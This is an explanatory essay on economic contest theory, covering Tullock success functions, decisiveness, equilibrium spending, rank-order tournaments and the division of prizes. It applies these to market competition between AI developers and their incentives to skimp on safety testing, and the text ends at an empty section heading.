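# Market-share contests between AI developers and their incentives for safety

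## Two ways to reward rival AI developers

In a market-share contest between AI developers, each company's revenue depends on how capable its models are compared with its competitors'. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others spend heavily on chips and researchers to build better general-purpose models, and customers divide their spending among those models. Much of the theory about how this competition affects safety, including Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, instead assumes a race in which the first company to finish takes everything. Whether a developer competes for a share of the market or for the whole prize changes how much it gains by hurrying, and therefore how much it gives up when it stops to test a model or fix a fault.

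### A lead of 10 percent

Suppose two developers compete for customers who will spend $10 billion a year on AI models. Developer A's model scores 110 on a scale of capability, and Developer B's scores 100. (This is a simplification, since no single scale of capability exists.) If the leader takes the whole market, A earns $10 billion and B earns nothing. If customers split their spending in proportion to capability, A gets 52.4 percent (110/210) and B gets 47.6 percent, so A earns a little under half a billion dollars more than B.

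Plenty of divisions lie between those two. One way to get them is to raise each score to some power before taking proportions. With n developers whose capabilities are x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, developer i's share is

xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ)

The exponent m, the contest's decisiveness, sets how steeply the reward rises with relative performance. At m = 0, the developers split the money equally, regardless of capability. At m = 1, they split it in proportion to capability. As m grows, the outcome approaches winner-take-all.

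| Decisiveness | A's share | B's share | What B would gain by drawing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 50% | 50% | nothing |
| m = 1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | $0.24 billion |
| m = 5 | 61.7% | 38.3% | $1.17 billion |
| m = 20 | 87.1% | 12.9% | $3.71 billion |
| Leader takes all | 100% | 0% | $5 billion |

The last column assumes that developers with equally good models earn equal amounts. B's model and the customers' total budget are the same in every row, but closing the same gap is worth about twenty times as much to B in the bottom row as under proportional sharing.

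### Contests, effort and equilibrium

Economists call this kind of rivalry a contest. *An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of Beviá and Corchón's 2024 textbook, defines a contest as several agents competing for one or more prizes through costly actions, called effort. Its examples include lawsuits, election campaigns, wars and patent races. An AI developer's effort is mostly spending on computing power, salaries and data, which it cannot recover if the contest goes badly. If A and B had each spent $3 billion on their models, proportional sharing would leave A with a profit of $2.24 billion and B with $1.76 billion. If the leader took everything, A would make $7 billion and B would lose $3 billion.

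A contest success function is a formula that converts competitors' performance into shares or winning probabilities. The formula above is the Tullock form, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, and is also called the ratio form. Simple models use effort in place of performance, which assumes that a developer that spends 10 percent more always has a model that is 10 percent better. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on contests over several battlefields at once, recommends the m = 1 version for market competition, where rewards are partial and extra investment brings positive but shrinking gains.

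Those shrinking gains depend on m. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that returns to effort diminish throughout when m is 1 or less. When m is above 1, each extra unit of effort at first adds more to a developer's share than the one before. Hirshleifer also argued for an alternative, the logit or difference form, in which shares depend on the gap between performances rather than their ratio. Developer i's share is then e^(m·xᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression for every developer. With m = 0.04, a value that Hirshleifer plotted, A's 10-point lead gives it a 59.9 percent share. If both models double in capability, to 220 and 200, A's share stays the same in the ratio form because A is still 10 percent ahead. In the difference form, the gap doubles to 20 points and A's share rises to 69.0 percent.

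So choosing a formula means making an assumption about how customers respond as models improve. The values of m in the two forms are also on different scales. The difference form suits some AI questions well because the natural measure of a lead is often time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applied it to the dates on which competing labs reach a very advanced level of AI. With m at 0.075 per month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by about 2.5. If a lab arrives a year ahead of two rivals that arrive together, it has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

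Each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, so researchers who use contest models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every developer in it. Suppose A and B each test a model for three months before release. Either could win customers by cutting its testing to one month while the other kept to three. If both cut, neither gains on the other and both products are less well tested. This outcome is stable because neither can return to three months alone without losing customers. How much the developers spend at equilibrium depends on m, n and the total value they compete for, V.

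### Dividing the prize and steepening the reward

Discussions of AI races tend to conflate two properties of a contest: whether competitors can divide the prize, and how steeply the reward rises with relative capability, which m measures. Revenue is easy to divide, but a patent or an exclusive government contract is not.

The reward for a better model can rise gradually even when the prize is indivisible, as in a lottery contest. Suppose that A and B compete for one indivisible contract worth $10 billion, and the buyer is unpredictable enough that A's better model gives it only a 52.4 percent chance of winning. One developer will get the whole contract, but A's expected payoff before the decision is $5.24 billion, the same as it would earn from a proportional share of the market. A small improvement to A's model would also raise its expected payoff by the same amount under either arrangement.

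In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) compare three arrangements: the best performer wins everything, each competitor's chance of winning everything is proportional to performance, or competitors share the reward in proportion to performance. They found that the second and third have the same Nash equilibrium. Contest theorists routinely rely on this equivalence. Hirshleifer read the same formula as either a probability or a share, and Beviá and Corchón generally treat the two readings as interchangeable, though they note an exception for contests that unfold over time when a competitor can go bankrupt. That exception could matter for AI developers, since a company that borrowed against the $10 billion contract can survive with a 47.6 percent share but may not survive if it has a 47.6 percent chance of winning and loses. The equivalence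 also requires competitors to care only about the average outcome, and a developer that dislikes risk would prefer the share.

People who call a technology market winner-take-all often mean the reverse combination, a divisible prize with a steep reward. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of AI risks that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, defines "winner takes all" as a single company capturing a very large market share even if consumers only slightly prefer its products. This definition allows revenue to be divided, whereas the runner-up in a true winner-take-all race would get nothing. It therefore describes a share contest with a high m, similar to the m = 20 row of the table, where a developer whose model is 10 percent better gets 87 percent of the revenue.

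### Competitive pressure as a slope

Steepness matters more for safety than divisibility. In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2020), the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that developers who believe they are in an intense winner-take-all race will have a strong incentive to cut corners. A reader objected that competition often rewards safety, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that remains once a developer has done everything that also helps it compete. He defined competitive pressure as how much a developer's chance of winning rises for each extra unit it invests in winning, with its rivals' investment held fixed.

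On this account, a flat slope means little pressure, however large the prize. The slope is flat when luck alone decides the outcome. Dafoe calls this case a lottery. It corresponds to m = 0 and differs from a lottery contest, in which performance changes the odds. The slope is also flat for a developer so far ahead or behind that extra effort makes no difference. It can be very steep when rivals are close and investment reliably improves performance.

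The same idea applies to market share. Suppose two developers are evenly matched and one improves its model by 1 percent. At m = 1, its share rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, worth $25 million a year in the $10 billion market. At m = 20, its share rises by about 5 points, worth roughly $500 million. If the leader takes the whole market, the improvement is worth $5 billion.

When developers are far from a tie, a smooth payoff rewards improvement more than a steep one does. At m = 1, a developer with twice its rival's capability still gains about a fifth of a percentage point of market share from a 1 percent improvement, almost as much as it would at a tie. At m = 20, the same developer already has almost the whole market and gains almost nothing. A smooth payoff therefore puts pressure on leaders and laggards alike, while a steep one concentrates it on developers that are close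 together.

A developer's incentive to take risks depends on how steeply its chance of winning rises with its capability, multiplied by how much winning is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models these two factors separately for two countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In its logistic contest function, the more capable country's chance of winning rises as technological uncertainty shrinks, until the smallest advantage in capability guarantees victory. A separate parameter, W, sets the size of the winner's advantage. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely. If W is close to zero, losing is nearly as good as winning, so a country has little reason to take risks even when the smallest advantage guarantees victory.

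### What this has to do with precautions

A safety precaution is any step that lowers the chance or severity of harm but takes money, computing power or time. Examples are longer testing before release, research into controlling models, and holding a model back. Precautions take resources that a developer could have used to compete. Gan points out that serving customers, capability research and safety research all run on the same chips, so computing power used for one is unavailable for the others. In mathematical models of the problem, s usually stands for the share of a developer's resources that goes to safety.

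Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a company that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They add that many of the harms fall on third parties, which weakens a company's reason to pay for preventing them. The 2025 edition instead described the temptation to cut corners on testing because doing so might let one developer take the lead in capability. Losing the lead and losing market share amount to much the same thing in a very decisive contest, but in a less decisive one a developer can lose the lead and keep most of its revenue. Bengio and colleagues say that firms "may" be at a disadvantage if they delay, but do not estimate how much market share they would lose, which largely determines whether the damage is trivial or ruinous.

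A shared hazard is the risk of a disaster that harms every developer, as well as outsiders, whichever developer causes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) sets out a model that includes this risk and notes that older economic models of research races left it out. A drug company that loses a patent race loses its investment, but the winner's drug does not cause a disaster that harms the loser too.

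When a catastrophe would harm every developer, one that slows down protects its rivals as well as itself, but it alone bears the competitive disadvantage and remains exposed to its rivals' mistakes. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, there is a large reward for being first and a catastrophe hits every firm. In some circumstances, firms in the model keep racing even when the expected value of reaching the goal has turned negative, because dropping out would not save them from the disaster and staying in gives them a chance to win.

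Competition can also raise risk when there is no shared hazard. Dafoe observes that someone may rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up in a more intense contest. A shared hazard makes matters worse because each developer ignores part of the damage it might do. The steepness of the payoff determines what a developer earns by taking the risk.

Gan's calculations illustrate how much the steepness could matter when both forces are present. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research after AI automates machine-learning engineering and before it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, they put in 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Halving the contest's decisiveness cuts research to 8 percent of computing power and the probability to 49 percent. Doubling it raises research to 95 percent,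 the model's ceiling, and the probability to 81 percent. The share for safety stays at 5 percent in all three cases, so the change in risk comes entirely from speed.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the baseline decisiveness so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. The direction of the effect also depends on whether extra months make development safer, as they do in Gan's baseline, where safety knowledge accumulates with time. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or all bound by one rule.

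## How much effort a share contest draws out

In Tullock's 1980 model, two people bid for a political favour and each pays their bid, win or lose. Applied to AI developers, the model predicts how much of a market's revenue they will spend trying to take market share from each other.

### Solving the contest

Suppose n equally capable developers compete for total revenue V, and developer i spends xᵢ on improving its model. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, writes a competitor's payoff as its share of the prize minus the cost of its effort. Developer i's profit is therefore

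V·xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ) − xᵢ

An extra dollar of spending is worthwhile as long as it brings in more than a dollar of revenue. If pᵢ is developer i's market share, the extra dollar raises that share by m·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/xᵢ. The developer should stop where the extra revenue just covers the extra cost, which economists call the first-order condition:

V·m·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/xᵢ = 1

Identical developers spend the same amount in equilibrium, so each has a share of 1/n. Putting 1/n in place of pᵢ gives each developer's spending:

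x = m(n − 1)V/n²

Together, the developers spend m(n − 1)V/n.

With two developers, V = 100 and m = 1, each spends 25 and makes a profit of 25 from its half of the market. Neither can increase its profit by changing only its own spending. If one developer spent 35 while the other still spent 25, its share would grow to 58.3 percent but its profit would fall to 23.3, and if it spent only 15, its share would fall to 37.5 percent and its profit to 22.5.

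| Developers | Decisiveness | Spending by each | Total spending | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | m = 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | m = 1 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | m = 1 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | m = 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

As the number of rivals grows, each spends less but the industry spends more in total. Profits fall quickly, since each developer earns V/n² when m = 1, and this limits entry. If V = 100 and a developer could earn 4 by using its resources elsewhere, five would enter this market and a sixth would stay out, because six developers would earn only 2.8 each.

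A developer that cuts its spending below the equilibrium amount can't count on its rival to match the cut. When m = 1 and B spends y, A's best reply is √(100y) − y. If B cut its spending from 25 to 16, A would cut its own only to 24. A would also choose 24 if B raised its spending to 36.

### Steeper rewards

At equilibrium, spending rises in proportion to m. With two developers and m = 2, each spends 50, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. With m = 3, the formula gives 75 each, and both would lose 25. Either developer would do better by spending nothing.

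The formula fails in this way whenever m is greater than n/(n − 1), because each developer's profit, V(n − m(n − 1))/n², is then negative. The threshold is 2 for two developers, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. With three or more, some may drop out until the rest can cover their costs. If three developers compete and m = 1.6, two can each spend 40 and make a profit of 10, but the third would lose money however much it spent.

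This does not work for two developers when m is above 2. If B spends nothing, A can take the whole market with a tiny budget, but B can then take most of it with a slightly larger one. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. There is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each developer picks its budget at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing its strategy.

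Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, worked out some of these equilibria. In one of their examples, m is 3, the prize is worth 3 and two competitors can bid only whole numbers. Each bids 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Together they spend 2.57 on average, or 86 percent of the prize. Baye and colleagues proved that two competitors never spend more than the prize on average, whatever the value of m. When m is above 2 and they can bid any amount, they spend exactly the prize on average.

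As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays. With two bidders and a prize of 100, each is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. A bid of 60 then wins 60 percent of the time, so it earns 60 on average and costs 60. Every other bid also breaks even on average. The two bidders together spend 100 on average, but in half of all contests they spend more than the prize is worth.

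For two equal rivals, then, average spending stops rising once m reaches 2. If the contest becomes more decisive than that, each rival's budget becomes unpredictable.

Competitors in a winner-take-all contest spend less when luck matters more. In Cason and colleagues' model, two competitors seek a prize of 100, and chance raises or lowers each one's performance by up to 50 percent. The cost of effort rises with the square of the effort. Each competitor spends 50 and expects no profit if the better performer wins everything, but spends 12 and expects a profit of 38 if they share the prize in proportion to performance. When chance can change performance by up to 100 percent, each competitor's spending falls to 25 in the winner-take-all contest and to just under 10 in the share contest.

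### Shares, lotteries and risk

For developers that care only about their average profit, lottery and share contests have the same equilibrium because expected profit is the same in both. Suppose a developer spends x and has a probability p of winning the whole prize. It makes V − x if it wins and loses x if it does not, so its expected profit is

p(V − x) + (1 − p)(−x) = pV − x

In a lottery contest, a developer with probability p of winning the whole market has the same expected earnings as it would from a market share of p, so the first-order condition is also the same. In the example with two developers and m = 1, each spends 25 in either contest. Each then makes 25 for certain in the share contest, while in the lottery contest one makes 75 and the other loses 25.

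Risk aversion makes spending differ between the two contests. It has no effect in the share contest, where the outcome is certain once both developers have chosen their budgets. In the lottery contest, an extra dollar improves a developer's odds of winning but also increases its loss if it fails. *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) makes the common assumption that a competitor's aversion to a given gamble does not change with its wealth. Under this assumption, if both developers would accept a sure 38 in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing, each would spend about 23 in the lottery contest, compared with 25 in the share contest. If they would accept a sure 28, each would spend about 19 in the lottery contest.

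Risk aversion does not always reduce spending. Gan notes that the direction of the effect depends on liability, meaning how much of its losses a competitor has to bear. Suppose each developer borrows its whole budget and repays it only if it wins. Losing then costs it nothing, and even developers indifferent to risk spend 33 each. Risk-averse developers spend more, because extra spending lowers their chance of ending up with nothing and reduces their profit only if they win. If they value profit by its square root, for example, each spends 50. In a share contest with the same loans, both developers could repay, so each would spend 25. A lottery contest between companies that can default may therefore be considerably more intense than a contest for market share.

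### Patent races as lottery contests

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, found that companies in some well-known models of innovation have the same incentives as in a Tullock contest, even though only one company can win a patent. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe two versions of the result.

The first is an innovation tournament. Companies pay for experiments, each experiment produces a design of random quality, and the company with the best design wins the whole prize. Every experiment has the same chance of producing the best design, so a company that runs 30 of the industry's 50 experiments has a 60 percent chance of winning. This is the ratio form with m = 1, except that the number of experiments must be whole. The prize also grows with the total number of experiments, because more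 experiments produce a better winning design on average. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of 9 designs averages 0.9 and the best of 19 averages 0.95. The equivalence also holds for a fixed prize, given a suitable change to the distribution of quality.

The second is a patent race, in which the first company to make a discovery gets the prize. Loury (1979) analysed this kind of race in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each company's spending determines the rate at which it is likely to succeed. If A's rate is 3 percent a month and B's is 2 percent, A has a 60 percent chance of being first.

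A prize is worth less the later it arrives. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, treats the interest rate as an additional competitor that takes a share of the prize. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, A's expected winnings are 3/(3 + 2 + 1), or 50 percent of the prize, and B's are 33 percent. The match with the Tullock contest becomes exact as the interest rate approaches zero, provided that the discovery rate rises with spending to a power m no greater than 1 and the prize is not too large.

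In this kind of patent race, the winner takes everything, but companies have no more incentive to spend than in a proportional contest for a market of the same value. Two equal companies competing for a patent worth 100 would spend at most 50 between them. If the bigger spender always won, they would spend a combined 100 on average.

Loury's model, however, leaves out the important fact that AI developers can build up a lead, because they carry over code, data and experience from one AI model to the next. Doraszelski (2003) explains that discovery times in Loury's model are memoryless: a company that has done years of research is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that has just started, if both spend the same amount today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that such a contest is not really a race, because no company can pull ahead.

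The Tullock contest can also describe ordinary competition between companies selling a product, as Jia and colleagues note. Suppose customers always spend V in total, and each company decides how much to produce. The price is V divided by the industry's total output, so each company's revenue is V multiplied by its share of that output. This is the share contest with m = 1, with production costs in place of effort.

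### Ratios and differences

All these results use the ratio form. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both the ratio form and the difference form from axioms, or basic assumptions about how a contest works. In terms of market share, the first five are:

- Every developer that makes some effort gets some share.
- A developer's share rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals' effort.
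- Developers that make the same effort get the same share, whoever they are.
- The effort of a developer outside the contest has no effect on the shares of those in it.
- If one developer leaves, the others keep the same shares relative to each other.

Together, these axioms imply that a formula converts each developer's effort into a score, and each developer's share is its score divided by the sum of all developers' scores. A sixth axiom determines the formula, which takes the ratio form if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves shares unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does.

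The fifth axiom is the most doubtful, and its weakness affects both forms. Suppose A has 40 percent of the market, and B and C have 30 percent each. If C leaves, the axiom implies that A will have 57 percent and B 43 percent. But if B and C both specialise in cheap coding models, most of C's customers will probably go to B. Corchón makes a similar objection using a sports league, where removing one team can change the relative chances of the other two.

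Jia and colleagues also trace the two forms to different kinds of luck. When luck multiplies the effect of effort, a particular distribution of luck produces the ratio form. When luck adds to or subtracts from effort, another distribution produces the difference form. In both cases, a higher m means luck matters less.

The choice of form can greatly change the predicted spending. In the ratio form, an extra dollar buys less market share as everyone's budgets grow, whereas in the difference form, an extra dollar at a tie buys the same share however much both developers already spend. Suppose two equal developers compete for a market worth $100 under the difference form. If m is 0.02, an extra dollar at any tie brings in 50 cents, so both spend nothing and split the market. If m is 0.05, it brings in $1.25, so each developer wants to outspend the other and no pair of equal budgets is stable.

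Hirshleifer used the difference form to show that peace, with neither side spending anything, could be an equilibrium. Peace can't last under the ratio form, because a single dollar wins the whole prize if the rival spends nothing. The difference form can also produce a stable contest with positive spending if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. With m = 0.04 and a cost of x²/100, each developer chooses an effort of 50, which costs it 25.

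### Unequal rivals

Real developers differ in their costs, for example because some design their own chips. Suppose B pays twice as much as A for the same improvement, with V = 100 and m = 1. In equilibrium A gets two thirds of the market and B gets one third. Both spend 22.2, so total spending is 44.4, compared with 50 when their costs are equal. A's profit is 44.4 and B's is 11.1.

B stays in the market despite its disadvantage, but even a proportional share contest can drive out a weak third developer. Corchón's solution implies that if two developers have equal costs, a third will make no effort when its costs are at least twice theirs.

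How a developer reacts to new competition also depends on its share. Jensen finds that a competitor with at least half of the total increases its effort when a new rival enters or an existing rival's costs fall. One with less than half reduces its effort, unless the change also helps it directly.

Inequality also affects who would benefit from a truce. Two equal developers would each prefer to split the market without spending anything, since each would then make 50 instead of 25. But a developer with a cost advantage of more than about 2.4 to 1 would rather compete than accept half. Corchón derives this threshold for competitors who place different values on the prize.

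### When spending enlarges the market

So far V has been fixed, so one developer's gain in revenue is another's loss. But better models may also attract new customers. Corchón allows for this by making the prize equal to a fixed amount, V₀, plus a times the competitors' total effort. When m = 1, developer i's profit becomes

pᵢV₀ + a·xᵢ − xᵢ

Each developer recovers a fraction a of whatever it spends, so a dollar of effort really costs it only 1 − a. Spending per developer rises to (n − 1)V₀/(n²(1 − a)). (If a were 1 or more, developers would have no reason to stop spending.)

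With two developers, V₀ = 100 and a = 0.5, each spends 50, compared with 25 when the market is fixed at 100. The market grows to 150, and each developer receives 75 and makes a profit of 25, the same as in the fixed market. If the market had grown to 150 for reasons unrelated to their spending, each would have spent 37.5 and made a profit of 37.5. When growth comes from the developers' own efforts, customers get better models, but the developers spend all the extra revenue on competing and have no more profit to pay for precautions.

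## Contests that also reward second and third place

In a share contest, any improvement to a developer's model brings in some extra revenue, whereas rewards in a rank-order tournament depend only on finishing order. A developer that beats its nearest rival by one point on a test earns as much as one that wins by fifty, so an improvement pays only if it moves the developer up a place or makes it less likely to fall a place.

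### The gap between prizes

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) used this idea to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although their skills do not. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that motivates people in more junior jobs to perform well.

In their model, two workers compete for a winner's prize, W₁, and a loser's prize, W₂. Each worker's output is the sum of skill, which is costly to acquire, and luck. Two workers with the same costs both invest in skill until

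(W₁ − W₂)·g(0) = C′(μ)

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more skill. The g(0) on the left is how much one more unit of skill raises a worker's chance of winning when the two workers are level, and it shrinks as luck varies more. Workers therefore try harder when the gap between the prizes is wider and luck varies less.

Suppose two equally capable AI developers compete for prizes of $70 billion and $30 billion, and luck shifts each one's test score according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. One extra point of capability raises a developer's chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, which is worth $1.13 billion. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the extra point would be worth half as much. Adding $20 billion to both prizes would make the contest more attractive to enter but would not change the value of an extra point.

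If luck plays too small a part, no pair of fixed investments is stable, as in a very decisive Tullock contest. Lazear and Rosen also showed that competing employers choose a prize gap at which workers invest the efficient amount, just as they would if paid for each unit they produced. That result doesn't carry over to AI developers, because nobody sets the gap between first and second place in the AI market to balance the benefits of faster progress against its drawbacks.

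### Three developers, three ways to pay them

Suppose developers A, B and C have capabilities of 110, 100 and 80, and the market is worth 100. The contest could award a single prize of 100, award prizes of 60, 30 and 10 for first, second and third place, or split the market in proportion to capability.

Luck affects the finishing order, and the chance of coming first follows the difference form with m = 0.1. The same formula then gives the remaining two developers' chances of coming second. A has a 73 percent chance of finishing ahead of B, and B has an 88 percent chance of finishing ahead of C. Luck plays no part in the proportional split. The table gives each developer's average revenue and, in brackets, what a small improvement is worth to it, per point of capability.

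| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 70.5 (2.08) | 25.9 (1.92) | 3.5 (0.34) |
| 60/30/10 | 50.7 (0.69) | 35.6 (0.80) | 13.7 (0.33) |
| Proportional | 37.9 (0.21) | 34.5 (0.23) | 27.6 (0.25) |

With a single prize, A and B both have a strong reason to improve, while C is too far behind to gain much. Prizes of 60, 30 and 10 cut A's incentive by two thirds and B's by more than half. C's incentive hardly changes, because the chance of coming second strengthens it but the payment for coming last weakens it. If the prizes were 60, 40 and 0, an extra point of capability would be worth 0.53 to C. Under the proportional split, C has the strongest incentive of the three developers, though all three incentives are weak. If extra testing reduced a developer's capability by one point, the figures in brackets would also be roughly the revenue it lost.

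The single prize creates strong incentives here partly because luck is modest. If luck were ten times as large (m = 0.01), A, B and C would earn 37.8, 34.2 and 28.0 on average from the single prize, almost exactly what they earn under the proportional split.

### One prize or several

The table holds capabilities fixed, but developers choose how hard to work, partly in response to each other. In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a competition's organiser should divide £100 between first and second prizes, and proposed a ratio of 3 to 1. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, pointed out that the answer depends on the organiser's goal, which Galton never stated. They looked for the division that produces the most total effort on average.

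In Moldovanu and Sela's model, luck plays no part, so whoever makes the most effort comes first. Competitors differ in ability, so effort costs some less than others, and each knows only its own ability. Moldovanu and Sela proved that a single prize is best when costs are linear (each unit of effort costs the same) or concave (each unit costs less than the one before).

In one example, three competitors have linear costs, and each one's cost per unit of effort is between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the total prize money is 100, the most able possible competitor, with a cost of 0.5, makes an effort of 155 for a single prize but only 61 for two equal prizes, because coming second is then as good as winning. A competitor of middling ability, with a cost of 0.75, raises its effort from 30 to 42. Average effort falls from 45 to 39 because the most able competitors reduce their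 effort by more than the less able increase theirs.

Several prizes can produce more effort than one if costs are convex, meaning that each unit of effort costs more than the one before. Convex costs seem likely for AI developers, at least in the short run, because companies that want to grow faster have to bid for scarce chips and researchers. In the same example, if costs rise with the square of effort, the best division is about 63 for first place and 37 for second. Average effort is then about 4 percent higher than with a single prize.

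In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) reached the stronger conclusion that making prizes more unequal always discourages effort when competitors are identical and costs are convex. *Choosing your own luck*, which adds deliberate risk-taking to their contest, notes that the opposite holds if costs are concave.

Suppose three identical developers are ranked by effort and compete for prizes totalling 100, where last place wins nothing and an effort of x costs x²/100. As in the two-bidder all-pay auction, the developers randomise their effort and expect no profit. Each therefore spends a third of the prize money on average, however the prizes are divided between first and second place.

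The division does affect how much spending varies. With a single prize, a developer spends anything from 0 to 100, and half the time it spends less than 25. With two prizes of 50, it never spends more than 50, and half the time it spends more than 37.5. When costs are convex, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so uneven spending produces less effort on average. Average effort is 50 with a single prize, 54.9 with prizes of 60 and 40, and 55.5 with two prizes of 50. If costs were linear, average effort would be the same in all three cases.

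This pattern depends on the last-place contestant receiving nothing. Prizes of 60, 30 and 10 are equivalent to a guaranteed 10 for everyone plus a contest for prizes of 50 and 20, and average effort falls to 45.

The two results differ mainly because they assume different things about ability. When abilities differ and are private, a large first prize draws a lot of effort from the most able competitors, so costs favour more equal prizes only if they are convex enough to outweigh that advantage. When competitors are identical, a large first prize has no such advantage, so any convexity favours more equal prizes. Baranski and Goel (2024) consider Fang and colleagues' assumption that competitors know each other's abilities quite restrictive. AI developers probably fall in between, since they can test each other's released models but know less about the ones still in development.

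More effort is not necessarily good. Moldovanu and Sela mention lobbying, where an organiser might want to minimise wasteful effort. With linear costs, two equal prizes would do that. A government that wanted AI developers to race less might divide a large contract between two of them. But if developers are similar and their costs are convex, dividing the contract could make them race harder.

### Testing multiple prizes

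The models above with convex costs leave out luck. *Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests* (Sheremeta, 2009) reports an experiment on contests where luck matters a great deal. Most of the 132 participants, all students at Purdue University, played 30 rounds of each of two kinds of contest. In most sessions, a player received 60 francs (an experimental currency) each round and could spend any of it to improve their chance of winning. A player's chance of winning the first prize equalled their share of the group's spending. If there was a second prize, the computer then drew its winner from the remaining players in the same way.

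In three of the contests, groups of four players competed for 120 francs in prizes. In the fourth, two players competed for 60 francs, so the prize money per player was the same.

| Prizes | Predicted spending per player | Actual spending per player | Prize money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 120 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 100% |
| 90 and 30 | 20.0 | 29.3 | 98% |
| 60 and 60 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 72% |
| 60 for each pair | 15.0 | 19.7 | 66% |

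Theory predicts the most spending when there is a single prize. Extra spending improves a player's chance of coming first, but the winner can't also take second prize, so adding one reduces the gain from spending more. Sheremeta notes that convex costs would not change the predicted order of spending. Each player in this kind of contest has one best budget and no reason to randomise, so dividing the prize can't make spending less erratic, whereas it does in Fang and colleagues' contest.

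The results followed the predicted order, but the single prize led to only slightly more spending than the 90/30 division, and the difference was statistically significant only in the last 15 rounds. Dividing the money equally had a much larger effect. Players also varied widely: some never spent anything, while others averaged about 50 francs.

How much players spent depended heavily on how much money they had. When Sheremeta gave 12 students 40 francs a round instead of 60, average spending fell from 30.0 to 21.6 for the single prize and from 29.3 to about 21 for the 90/30 division. The order of the four contests by spending is therefore better evidence about prizes than the amounts spent.

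Other evidence is mixed. *Designing Sales Contests* reports two laboratory experiments and two field experiments in which trained salespeople sold fundraising sponsorships to companies. Contests with more than one winner worked better than those with only one, but making the winners' prizes unequal did not increase sales. Sheremeta describes a study of American road races in which Lynch and Zax found faster times where the gaps between prizes were larger. The effect disappeared once they accounted for runners' ability, which suggests that big prizes attracted faster runners but didn't make anyone run faster. A large reward for the leading AI developer could similarly attract strong competitors even if it had little effect on those already competing.

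### Ranks and shares in the AI market

AI developers compete for rank when a buyer chooses one supplier for many users. For example, a phone maker that needs a default assistant might pick the best model it can find, pay nothing extra for a wide margin of victory, and keep the runner-up as a backup. The backup contract is a second prize. Moldovanu and Sela point out that runners-up in procurement contests often serve as "second sources".

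Public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores, can have a similar effect. Lazear and Rosen argued that paying by rank makes sense when rank is easier to observe than output. A small business may struggle to measure how much more work one model would do than another, but it can see which ranks first. A software company that tests models on its own code can respond to the size of the difference, and may decide that a slightly worse model at half the price is better value.

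Revenue can be close to proportional to model quality even if every customer uses only one supplier. Suppose a thousand companies each run their own tests and buy whichever model does best. Their needs differ and their test results vary by chance, so a slightly better model wins slightly more of the contracts. If all thousand rely on the same leaderboard, a few points of luck in one test can decide every contract. Customers who use several models, perhaps a cheap one for routine work and a stronger one for difficult problems, also help divide revenue among developers.

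How much a developer loses by missing first place also depends on the length of customers' contracts. If customers can switch whenever the lead changes, a developer that misses first place for a month loses about a month of their spending. If they sign exclusive five-year contracts, a developer that is a month late may lose five years of revenue.

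## When rivals gamble and when they play safe

A developer that expects to finish second can spend more, or it can gamble with the budget it has. It might train its next model with an untested method that could produce a breakthrough or a failure, or release a model early and hope that no serious fault appears. In contest theory, this is a choice of variance, meaning how widely the possible results spread around their average. More effort raises the average, while a pure gamble leaves it unchanged but makes both very good and very bad results more likely.

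### A gamble with the same average

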